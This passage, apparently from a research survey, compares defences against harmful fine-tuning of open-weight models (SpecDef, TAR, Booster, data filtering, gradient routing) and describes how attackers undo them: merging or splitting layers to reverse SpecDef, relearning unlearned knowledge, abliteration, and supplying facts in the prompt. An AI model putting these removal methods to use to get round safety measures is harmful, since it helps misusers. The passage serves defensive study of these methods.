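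On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the defences had almost no effect by the end of the attack. The six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one scored 0.528. The defences also did little to delay the rise in harmfulness. In most runs across all four models, it rose during the first third of the attack, as it did in the undefended model.

VAA, which trains refusals to survive small changes in the weights, withstood the attack on one model, Zephyr, keeping harmfulness below 0.07 throughout at every learning rate. But it had lowered Zephyr's general ability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack began. On Qwen3-8B, VAA's effect was closer to self-destruction. At the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255.

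Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once, on a single collection of harmful answers, and did not include TAR. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, tests both TAR and Booster against attacks of 2,000 steps or more. Attack variants designed to get around a defence had an average success rate of about 80% against Booster and 84% to 85% against TAR.

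All of these groups concentrated on fine-tuning. None of TamperBench's nine attacks removes the refusal direction from the weights, an edit that takes little compute and got past SEAM in the tests by Kuo and colleagues. The benchmark's published results also don't include SEAM. A worst case from TamperBench is therefore a lower bound, since a wider set of attacks could only raise it.

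## Making the weights slow to train, and the limit on doing so

TAR, SEAM and Booster are produced by training, so their designers can report how long they lasted against particular attacks but can't prove how long they will last against others. Rosati and colleagues, who compared learning rates in the previous section, looked for a defence with a mathematical guarantee. They rewrite a model's weights so that its answers stay the same but fine-tuning either becomes extremely slow or wrecks the model. They call this convergence-rate control, because training converges when it settles on weights with a low loss. They also prove that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it.

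### Why curvature limits the learning rate

Fine-tuning moves each weight against the slope of the loss. Curvature measures how fast that slope changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, the slope predicts the change in loss well only over a very short distance, and a large step overshoots the low point.

A loss with just two weights, a and b, is enough to see the effect:

L = ½(10,000a² + b²)

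The loss is lowest at a = 0 and b = 0, and its curvature is 10,000 along a and 1 along b. One step at learning rate η multiplies a by (1 − 10,000η) and b by (1 − η). If η is above 0.0002, a grows at every step and training diverges. If η is 0.0001, a reaches zero in one step, but b shrinks by only 0.01% per step and takes about 6,900 steps to halve. One sharp direction therefore limits the learning rate, which slows progress in all the others.

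A real model has a second derivative for every pair of weights. The table of these derivatives, called the Hessian, has 64 quintillion entries for a model with 8 billion weights. Nobody can calculate that many, so Rosati and colleagues looked for a way to control the sharpest curvature through the weight matrices alone.

### From weight matrices to curvature

A matrix turns one list of numbers into another, stretching it by different amounts in different directions. Its singular values are the amounts it stretches along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest, σ₁, is the most the matrix can stretch any list.

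In a network with one weight per layer, the output is

f = w₃ · w₂ · w₁ · x

The second derivative of f for the pair w₁ and w₃ is w₂ · x. Making w₂ 10,000 times larger therefore makes that curvature 10,000 times larger too. Rosati and colleagues prove a version for whole matrices:

σ₁(H) ≥ σ(A) · σ₁(W) · σ(C) · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂

H is the Hessian, W is a weight matrix, and A and C are the parts of the network on either side of it. The two cosines measure the alignment between the directions these matrices stretch. If either cosine is zero, meaning there is no alignment, the bound is useless. In tests on tiny random networks with σ₁(W) set to 1,000, the bound averaged 309 and the true value averaged 580.

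### How SpecDef changes the weights

Enlarging singular values by itself would ruin the model's answers. SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, avoids this in three steps:

1. Choose some of the model's weight matrices and split each into its singular values and their directions.
2. Multiply the largest singular values by a number α, which turns W into W′.
3. Insert a new layer C directly after W′ that shrinks the same directions by the same factor, so that C · W′ = W.

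Suppose W stretches one direction by 3 and another by 2. If α = 10,000 is applied to the first direction, W′ stretches that direction by 30,000, and C brings the stretch back to 3. The model's output stays the same apart from rounding errors.

The curvature rises only for some pairs of weights. With one weight per layer, the altered network is f = w₃ · c · v · w₁ · x, where v is 10,000w₂ and c, the inserted layer, is 1/10,000. For the pair w₁ and w₃, the second derivative is still w₂ · x, because the changes in c and v cancel. For the pair w₁ and c, it is w₃ · v · x, which is 10,000 times larger than it would be if the inserted layer did nothing. The paper's written proof uses the first pair, so it doesn't establish the rise, but its numerical checks use the second pair, where the curvature does rise. The slowdown therefore depends on the attacker training the inserted layer. In this small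 example, holding c fixed would avoid the extra curvature.

SpecDef requires no training. Changing ten layers of gpt-oss-20b takes less than 15 seconds, whereas TAR needs hundreds of rounds of simulated attacks. If the developer changes every layer, the inserted layers can double the model's size.

To choose α, the developer finds the lowest learning rate at which the model still learns, which is about one millionth for many language models. If α is large enough, training diverges at any rate above this minimum and has no useful effect below it.

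### Tests on language and image models

SpecDef had almost no effect on ordinary ability. Even with α at one billion, Llama 3.1 8B's scores on four general tests changed by at most one point.

Rosati and colleagues tested resistance to relearning, which means recovering removed knowledge by fine-tuning on related material. They took a version of the same model in which another method had suppressed knowledge of biosecurity, applied SpecDef to five layers with α = 10,000, and fine-tuned the model on hazardous biology at five learning rates. Every run diverged, which they defined as a doubling of the model's perplexity on ordinary text, and nearly all had done so by the first check, after ten steps. They count a ruined model as a success for the defence. The model's average scores stayed between 19% and 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Without SpecDef, the model passed 60% after 26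 to 120 steps.

Refusals were harder to protect. With α = 10,000 and the lowest learning rate, at least one of three runs made Llama answer harmful requests within about 20 steps, while the unprotected model took 293 on average. SpecDef stopped all the runs only when α was a million. Enlarging the singular values also enlarges the gradients, so training can go faster as long as it doesn't diverge. A developer who chooses too small an α may help the attacker.

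The same thing happened with gpt-oss-20b, which the team fine-tuned with low-rank adapters. At the lowest learning rate, the unprotected model took 580 steps to become harmful. With α = 1,000, runs ended after an average of 16 steps, some because the model had collapsed and others because the attack had worked. With α = 10,000, every run diverged.

For images, the researchers used a version of Stable Diffusion whose makers had erased its ability to depict nudity. Before any attack, a detector found nudity in 32 of 205 images. After fine-tuning with an adapter, it found nudity in 119. IMMA, an earlier defence for image models, reduced that number to 62, and SpecDef reduced it to zero. With α = 10,000, changing 25 of the 48 matrices in one part of the model was enough to reach zero, but changing only five left 83 images with nudity.

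A count of zero could also come from an attacked model that no longer makes usable pictures. In a parallel test, the attacker tried to restore an erased ability to imitate Van Gogh. With α = 10,000 and either 25 or all 48 of those matrices changed, the protected model produced only black images. At much lower learning rates, α = 10,000 gave no measurable protection in that test, but α = 1,000,000 still did.

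### Undoing SpecDef

The easiest way to undo SpecDef is to multiply each inserted layer by the matrix before it. Since C · W′ = W, this gives back the original matrix, and the model returns to its original size. Rosati and colleagues write that SpecDef "is not secure" for this reason. They did not try to disguise the inserted layers, because they had found a more general attack that would work even on a disguised version.

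A disguised version might hide the compensation in a neighbouring layer, so that the attacker has no obvious pair to merge. The general attack doesn't require knowing the original weights. It replaces a matrix that has a large stretch with several matrices in a row that each stretch by less. If k matrices split a stretch of σ equally, each stretches by the k-th root of σ. No other division makes the largest stretch smaller, because the k stretches have to multiply to at least σ.

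Let M be the largest singular value anywhere in a network with n layers. The theorem is that an attacker can reduce it to

M^(1/k)

by adding at most (k − 1)n layers. The table works this out for M = 10,000 and a network with 30 layers.

| Matrices sharing each stretch (k) | Largest singular value | Layers added, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 90 |

If the attacker's training works normally once the largest singular value is down to r, they need a k of log M / log r, rounded up. For r = 100, they need k = 2 when M is 10,000 and k = 4 when M is 100 million, so a developer who raises M ten-thousandfold only doubles the k the attacker needs.

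Rosati and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with one layer changed. Adding one layer undid an α of 100,000, adding two undid a million, and adding three undid a billion. In each case the model scored above 60% on the biosecurity questions within 30 to 130 steps, compared with 80 steps for the same attack without SpecDef. The results suggest that training could still work with a multiplier of about 300 in one layer but not with 1,000.

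Undoing SpecDef this way takes more memory and time when the developer has changed every layer, because moderate stretches in many layers multiply together. For SmolLM2, a small model with 360 million weights, the attacker had to make the protected model about four times larger to overcome an α of 100,000, six times larger for a million and ten times larger for ten million. The paper reports that memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Ten steps were enough to remove this model's refusals without SpecDef, and if ten were still enough for the enlarged model, they would take 75 seconds.

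The extra size would matter more for a large model. Changing every layer of an 8-billion-weight model could double it to 16 billion, and a fourfold increase from there would bring it to 64 billion. That is slightly smaller than the largest Llama 2 model, which Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned for less than $200. An attacker who can merge the layers avoids even this expense.

### What the step counts guarantee

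The theory behind convergence-rate control includes two formulas for the number of training steps T. Let c be an upper limit on the curvature and d the distance from the starting weights to the ones the attacker wants. For ordinary gradient descent on a smooth loss, the formula is

T = (c · d / ε)²

where ε is how flat the loss has to be at the end. For a faster method on a bowl-shaped loss, it is

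T = √(2c · d² / ε) − 1

where ε is how close the loss has to get to its minimum. Multiplying the curvature limit by 100 multiplies the first number by 10,000 and the second by only about 10, so the size of the predicted slowdown depends heavily on which setting resembles real fine-tuning.

The paper writes both formulas with a "greater than or equal to" sign and calls them lower bounds, but the proofs show only that T steps are enough, and fewer might be too. A lower bound on the attacker's work would have to show that no method available to them could finish sooner on this particular model. Mathematicians have shown that, for the hardest bowl-shaped losses, no method using only gradients can improve on the second formula's dependence on curvature, but a language model's loss may not be that hard.

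In one case, training was faster with higher curvature. At its highest learning rate, Muon, a training method that evens out the size of its updates across directions, took an average of 316 steps to restore the biosecurity score without SpecDef and 140 with α = 1,000. All the Muon runs diverged once α reached 100,000. Sophia and AdaHessian, two methods that estimate curvature as they train, did worse than Muon against SpecDef.

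For methods like these, the theory depends on how quickly the curvature changes. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee here is only "permissive", meaning that larger singular values allow the curvature to change faster but don't always force it to.

The claim that training becomes unstable is better supported. If the curvature is c, plain gradient descent with a learning rate above 2/c overshoots along the sharpest direction, as in the example with two weights. But the bound on c comes from the curvature of the network's output, and it applies to the loss only while the model still fits the training examples badly. Close to a good fit, another part of the loss's curvature can partly offset the effect.

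The theorem on undoing the defence also has limits. It proves that an attacker can shrink the largest singular value, but the evidence that fine-tuning then works again comes from experiments. It also gives only an upper bound on how much the attacker must add, so the actual amount may be lower. Rosati and colleagues think attacks that add less are unlikely, but merging the layers is one, at least against SpecDef.

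A companion theorem extends the result from SpecDef to other defences that depend on raising curvature without limit. If the inputs are bounded and the network's other components don't change too sharply, only the weight matrices can raise curvature this way, so any such defence must put large singular values somewhere in the weights, where an attacker can find them and scale them down. The assumptions are reasonable for current language models, but the paper proves the theorem for a simplified network and argues less rigorously that it extends to real ones.

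### Defences outside the theorem

Rosati and colleagues apply their conclusion to any method that works by making harmful fine-tuning slow, which is a broader claim than their measurements support. In the earlier defences they examined, including TAR and RepNoise, the singular values closely resembled those of the unprotected model, and none was above about 15, so an attacker who divides layers would have no inflated singular values to reduce.

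These defences seem to work the opposite way, by moving the weights to where the loss on harmful text is nearly flat, so the gradient is tiny. Applying SpecDef mildly removes that flatness and so works as an attack. At a low learning rate, it cut the number of training steps RepNoise withstood from 510 to 26. TAR's average fell from 510 to 70, though at least one of those runs damaged the model and the average score reached only 51%. The evidence against the older defences therefore comes from experiments, and the theorem adds little to it.

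The paper considers two other ways to slow an attacker. A developer could look for weights from which training gets stuck at a high loss, but such weights are rare in large networks and hard to find, and an attacker can easily escape them by adding random noise to the updates. Or the developer could start the attacker far from the weights they want. This is difficult because a pretrained model's weights are already close to good ones for most tasks, but it is easier when the model never learned the relevant material.

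Another way to slow training is to make the network deeper. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026), Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues replace one of the main components of each layer with a long stack of very thin ones. They train each stack to imitate the component it replaces, then train the stacks together to match the original model's probabilities for the next token. They expect the added depth to make fine-tuning unstable and the usual settings to stop working. Each stack only approximates the original component, so an attacker can't recover the original by multiplying matrices. The attacker could presumably train ordinary components to imitate the stacks, but this would take more work than undoing SpecDef.

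None of these defenses affects an attack that involves no training. SpecDef leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so supplying the first words of an answer works as well as before. Abliteration should work too, since activations outside the altered layers stay the same. Rosati and colleagues also exclude attackers who can afford to train a new model on the protected model's answers. They conclude that further progress will require methods that do something other than control how fast training converges.

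### Accidental misuse and determined attackers

Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, from security, where somebody is. SpecDef may be useful for safety. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes an ordinary model on discharge letters can weaken the model's refusals without noticing. With SpecDef at full strength, the training fails within a few steps, so the hospital finds out that it can't modify the model this way.

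But SpecDef blocks fine-tuning on any data, so the hospital can't train its discharge-letter model either. This removes one of the main reasons for choosing an open-weight model. SpecDef suits a developer that wants people to run its model only as released. The paper suggests that later versions might enlarge only the singular values that matter for harmful data, but it doesn't include one.

Choi, in *Secret Coordinates*, studies ways to rewrite a model's weights so that someone with a secret key can edit them more easily than someone without it. The developer could then give the hospital the key. So far, Choi has proved this advantage only for one kind of edit to a two-layer network without the nonlinear steps that real models use.

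Breaking a digital lock can have legal consequences even when the lock is easy to break. In *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues presented an earlier version of SpecDef and compared it to the digital locks on films and music, which many countries prohibit breaking. If similar rules covered AI models, a company that merged the inserted layers would find it hard to say that it had removed the safeguards by mistake.

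Such a rule would do little to stop an attacker who already intends to commit a serious crime. Rosati and colleagues expect the added difficulty and expense to deter only people with little skill or money, and they write that it would not stop a state from developing weapons. People without the skill can still download a copy that someone else has unlocked.

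## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, and most defences against fine-tuning try to stop attackers from getting at it. A developer can instead try to produce a model that doesn't have the knowledge. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to make a virus spread more easily can still draw on what it learned in pretraining once an attacker removes the refusals. If the model doesn't know the answer, the attacker has to train it on the missing knowledge or put that knowledge in the prompt.

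Filtering keeps text about a subject out of the training data, so that the model never learns about that subject. In tests so far, filtering has usually been harder to undo than unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge from a model after training.

### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Most unlearning methods are short rounds of fine-tuning. RMU, a common one, pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a random vector while keeping its activations on harmless text roughly unchanged. The model's score on hazardous questions then falls to about the level of guessing. The low score could mean that the knowledge is gone or only that the model has stopped using it. Trying to reteach the knowledge helps tell the two apart, because hidden knowledge should come back quickly.

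Rosati and colleagues compared how quickly models relearn removed knowledge at different learning rates. An unlearning method called ELM had lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on WMDP's biosecurity questions to 20%, which is worse than guessing. At the highest learning rate, the model passed 60% after 20 training steps, only 10 more than the original model took. With another unlearning method, GradDiff, it took 50 steps. Casper and colleagues write that attackers have consistently undone even the best unlearning methods within dozens of steps.

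Harmless training can also bring the knowledge back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used circuit breakers to suppress a model's knowledge of hazardous biology, then fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles. The suppression quickly stopped working. Qi and colleagues had already found that training on harmless text made TAR and RepNoise stop working too.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, directly compared RMU with filtering. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead. Before any attack, the model with RMU predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models did. During fine-tuning, its predictions improved almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually. At 1.8 billion weights, an attacker needed 13 times as much medical text to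 match an unfiltered model after the most thorough filtering as after RMU.

### The filter in Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues, who work at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained models from scratch on filtered text. They wanted the models to lack the knowledge that WMDP's biosecurity questions cover. Their full filter works in three steps:

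1. A language model reads 15,231 papers on hazardous biology and picks out scientific terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. After further checks, 6,178 terms remain.
2. A simple program searches every training document for these terms. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two and go straight into the training data.
3. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and rejects those it rates as hazardous.

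The word search needs no graphics processors, and the small model reads less than a tenth of the documents. Building and running the whole filter took 0.83% of the computation needed to train one model. The word list alone caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the rest from a mixture with more scientific papers and practice questions. O'Brien and colleagues focused on two versions of the filter. The strong version skips the third step and rejects every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.4% of the web pages and 9.4% of the later mixture. The weak version treats the web pages the same way but uses the small model on the mixture, which removed 5.0% of it.

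Measuring the effect was difficult because many WMDP questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three language models scored 50% to 55% when they saw only the answers. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly. They also made a harder version of the test, in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

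| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, guessable questions dropped | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the harder test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, and filtering hardly affected their general abilities. To check whether unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions explained the low scores, the researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 such questions from other subjects. Both gained about two points, so the gap remained.

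The unfiltered model knew little hazardous biology. It scored 43% on the first test in the table, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 65%. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep a small amount of hazardous knowledge out of a modest model, but it does not show how well filtering works for a leading one.

### Fine-tuning and circuit breakers

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on WMDP's collection of 24,453 papers on hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted all of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models protected by circuit breakers could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia didn't raise the filtered models' scores, so a hospital that trains one on its own letters probably wouldn't restore the knowledge by accident.

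O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a high barrier, because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They suggest that good training data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing time.

The filtered models were weaker against some attacks that don't change the weights. Showing the models 16 example questions with answers raised the scores of filtered models more than those of models with circuit breakers. Altering the activations also worked surprisingly well, but only on the multiple-choice test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this attack helped the models guess without giving them knowledge. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model made it more resistant to both attacks, but did little or nothing to improve its resistance to fine-tuning.

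The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping this would make the model even harder to retrain than only leaving out the dangerous knowledge. The model learned slightly more slowly in one test. In others, the false documents often raised its score, perhaps because they made it more familiar with biological language.

### A second attack on the filtered model

Rosati and colleagues also attacked the strongly filtered model. At their highest learning rate, it scored above 60% on WMDP's biosecurity questions after an average of 126 steps. Their attack had little in common with the one in *Deep Ignorance*, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict that paper's figure of 10,000 steps.

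| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | Scientific papers | 1,020 of WMDP's own questions |
| Longest attack | 10,000 steps of 16 passages | 510 steps of 6 questions |
| Learning rate, as a multiple of the lowest that Rosati and colleagues used | 20 | 10 and 30 |
| Test | Guessable questions dropped, or answers rated separately | 255 other WMDP questions |

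The learning rate alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since O'Brien and colleagues used a rate between the two that Rosati and colleagues tried on this model. The training material matters more. The model was trained on at most 756 questions in 126 steps, yet it then scored higher than its unfiltered counterpart, which was trained on all of the roughly 35 million web pages that the filter removed and gets 53% on the full set of questions without any attack.

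A few hundred questions can't replace that much text. The model more likely learned what correct answers in this benchmark tend to look like, which would also help it with the 255 questions it hadn't seen. Some real knowledge may have carried over too, because the questions cover related facts. Repeating the attack without the guessable questions in the test would help show how much.

Guessing doesn't explain the whole result, however. Models with earlier defences could learn the same tricks, yet at the highest learning rate the filtered model outlasted all of them, holding out for 126 steps compared with 66 for TAR. At a third of that rate, the filtered model had reached only 48% after 510 steps. But even the unfiltered model hardly learns at rates lower than that, so some of the slowness comes from the model itself rather than the filtering.

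The figure of 10,000 steps also has a weakness, because O'Brien and colleagues used one learning rate and trained only on papers. They acknowledge that other attacks would probably recover more. An attacker could train on papers first and then on questions. In both studies, filtering withstood fine-tuning for longer than the earlier defences did. In the test by Rosati and colleagues, only their own defence, SpecDef, did better than filtering, because every attack on it diverged. However, an attacker can undo SpecDef before fine-tuning. Neither study gives a reliable estimate of how many steps an attacker would need.

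### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and asked models each one with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. They had learned from the rest of their training data how to read and reason, and the prompt gave them the facts. A search tool could also supply those facts.

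Circuit breakers prevented this by disrupting the model's processing of hazardous text, wherever the text came from. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also put the summary in the prompt, every combination of defences failed.

How much this helps an attacker is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model. But a model can read faster than a person and combine many papers. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than other people at finding answers in their field online, so a model that knows the subject may also search better than one that doesn't. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

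### What filtering did for gpt-oss, and why toxicity is different

Filtering doesn't always work. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's study of how dangerous gpt-oss could become found that filtering had been ineffective for that model. They suggest that the results depend on how a developer filters the data. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to remove it, so it is hard to say more.

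There are other possible reasons. Large models can learn a fact from fewer examples, so the documents that a filter misses may matter more. Large models may also work out some hazardous facts from harmless ones. OpenAI also gave gpt-oss a web browser for its biology training, which would have let the model look up some of the information it lacked.

Filtering also seems to work better for technical knowledge than for dispositions, such as a tendency to be abusive or to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues studied safety pretraining, which tries to make a model safer through its original training data as well as through later refusal training. They found that removing toxic and harmful text sometimes made a model easier to attack with prompts, even after refusal training.

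O'Brien and colleagues found the same pattern in two of these models, each with 1.7 billion weights. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers.

They suggest that filtering works better against technical knowledge than against abusive or obedient behaviour because the behaviour requires less knowledge. To explain a laboratory method, a model needs exact facts that appear in a small share of documents, and a filter can remove most of those documents. Being abusive or obedient takes no special facts, and a model can pick up the behaviour from a few examples in a prompt. A model may even need to have seen abuse to recognize and avoid it. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has also failed to keep out technical knowledge on some narrow scientific topics.

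Removing a subject from a model's training data doesn't necessarily make it harder to teach the model to refuse questions about that subject. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained on their most thoroughly filtered data refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. The researchers think this model learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Models trained on data with whole medical documents removed did worse, refusing harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

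### Filtering words instead of documents

A document about something else can still contain a few useful sentences on a hazardous subject. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some French from French phrases quoted in English web pages. They therefore filtered individual tokens. A small classifier marks each token as medical or not, and the training loss becomes

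L = −Σ mᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where mᵢ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the medical tokens but never practises predicting them. A stricter version also replaces them with a placeholder so that the model can't read them. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology than removing whole documents.

The effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with the strict version was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Models trained with either kind of filter scored close to chance on two medical exams.

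Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a second defence on top of document filtering. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text, and used some of them to train the model in reverse. After every 50 ordinary steps, the model takes one step that makes medical text less probable:

w ← w + c · η · ∂L/∂w

This is the fine-tuning rule with its minus sign changed to a plus, and c sets the strength of the suppression. The table shows how much medical text, in millions of tokens, an attacker needed to make each model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

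| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression during pretraining multiplied the attacker's work by about 20, while RMU, applied after training, made little difference. Glarou and Jaggi don't know why suppression is so much more durable. Perhaps the model builds its other abilities around the missing knowledge, so adding it back takes more than restoring a few connections.

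All of these amounts are small. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data and far less than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, though the two measures aren't comparable. A small unfiltered model predicts medical text badly, so an attacked model can approach its performance just by learning how medical papers are written. Answering exam questions takes more facts. On medical questions, the largest model with suppression still did worse than the one with document filtering alone after a much longer attack.

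There is less evidence on data filtering outside language models. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left viral genomes out of its training data, but other researchers improved some of its hazardous abilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter. The paper trains protein models of several sizes on filtered and unfiltered data so that the two can be compared.

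### Copying a model without its hidden knowledge

Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help a developer whose model already contains dangerous knowledge. That developer can instead combine unlearning with distillation, first unlearning the knowledge in the original model, then training a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the original's output. Unlearning leaves hidden knowledge in the original's weights, but the new model copies only the original's output, so it should not pick up most of that knowledge.

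Rathi and Radford report that Lee and colleagues tried this in 2025 and produced models that matched those trained only on harmless data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the experiments covered models of up to 500 million weights and attacks of up to 500 steps. The developer also has to pay to train a second model, which could be very expensive for a leading system.

### Storing knowledge where it can be deleted

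Gradient routing lets the model learn the hazardous material, but only in weights that the developer can delete before release. During training, a mask controls which weights each piece of text can change. Hazardous text updates a reserved part of the model, and other text updates the rest. An attacker who downloads the remaining weights has to supply the missing knowledge, much as with a filtered model.

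The main attraction of gradient routing is that the labels needn't be perfect. When a filter misses a document, the model learns from it. With gradient routing, the reserved part of the model may already handle the subject well by the time an unlabelled document appears, and absorb much of what it teaches. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the original version was inefficient, ending training with about the same loss as a weakly filtered model only 20% of the way through. Their own version gave a better balance between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping the rest.

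*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to already trained models that contain many small networks, called experts. Such a model uses only a few experts for each token. The method adds new experts for hazardous knowledge. On hazardous text, it trains only these and the part of the model that chooses between experts. It then trains the original experts on ordinary text with the new ones switched off, so that the hazardous knowledge they already hold decays. The layers that all tokens share stay fixed throughout, so any hazardous knowledge in them remains after the developer deletes the new experts.

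Similar methods may work for dispositions, where filtering is weak. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses a removable adapter to absorb unwanted behaviour during reinforcement learning. It tested models with 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in ordinary fine-tuning. The largest model in earlier gradient routing work had 5 billion.

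### Knowledge that defenders need too

All of these methods require the developer to separate harmful knowledge from useful knowledge, and the two usually overlap. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, suppression hardly affected general text but made the model noticeably worse at biology and medical questions. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* includes "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccine", which appear in many documents a doctor would want a model to have read.

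Filtering is harder still for computer security. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether it can limit offensive hacking without also harming defensive work. A description of a software flaw is useful for both repairing and exploiting it. Much of hacking skill also comes from general programming ability, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model for programmers.

Security tasks also often supply the facts that filtering removes. When GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits, the fixes showed where the flaws were, so a model that had never read about those flaws could have started from the same information. Filtering is therefore likely to be less effective against hacking than against biological weapons, where more of the difficulty may lie in knowing specialist facts.

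A hospital that used a model without biological knowledge to summarize the records of patients with unusual infections would get worse summaries. It could make up for some of this by adding pages from a medical reference book to the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies with closed models could do the same on a larger scale, by training a model without the hazardous knowledge and connecting it to a specialist database only for customers they trust. The developer of an open-weight model can't restrict access this way, because anyone who downloads the model can connect it to any database they can find.

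## Testing a model without its safeguards before release

Filtered training data, like every other safeguard so far, can fail once attackers have the weights. A developer can plan for this by attacking its own model before release. The developer removes the safeguards, trains the model to be as dangerous as possible, measures what it can do, and uses the results to decide whether to publish the weights.

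If C(a) is the model's dangerous ability after an attack a, the developer publishes only if

max over a of C(a) + m < limit, for all the attacks it tries

The safety margin m allows for attacks that the developer didn't try or that nobody has invented yet. A high score shows that a model is dangerous, but a model may score low only because the testers were less skilled than some future attacker.

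### How OpenAI attacked gpt-oss

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b this way before releasing it in August 2025. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is a poor guide to how an altered copy will behave. OpenAI instead assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, the means to collect specialist data, and at least $1 million for computing. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on an existing one.

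OpenAI first removed the refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying. This brought the refusal rate close to 0% and left the model's score on a general science test about the same. OpenAI then trained one version for biology, with a web browser, and another for hacking, with a command line and a browser.

OpenAI compared the results with those from one closed model and three open-weight models. The closed model, a version of o3 trained not to refuse, represented what an attacker might get out of a hosted service by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into innocent questions. The open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, represented what attackers could already download. OpenAI did not fine-tune these three, but used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get past their refusals.

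The limit was the "High" level in OpenAI's risk framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

### What the altered model could do

The biology version did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the other three.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open-weight models |
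|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about the stages of creating a threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting procedures that are not online | Worse | Clearly better |

On the long-answer test, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question. The fine-tuned version scored above 20%, OpenAI's rough baseline for human experts. A developer that tested only the released version would have missed this capability. The model stayed below the expert baseline of 54% for finding errors in procedures, even after training for that skill.

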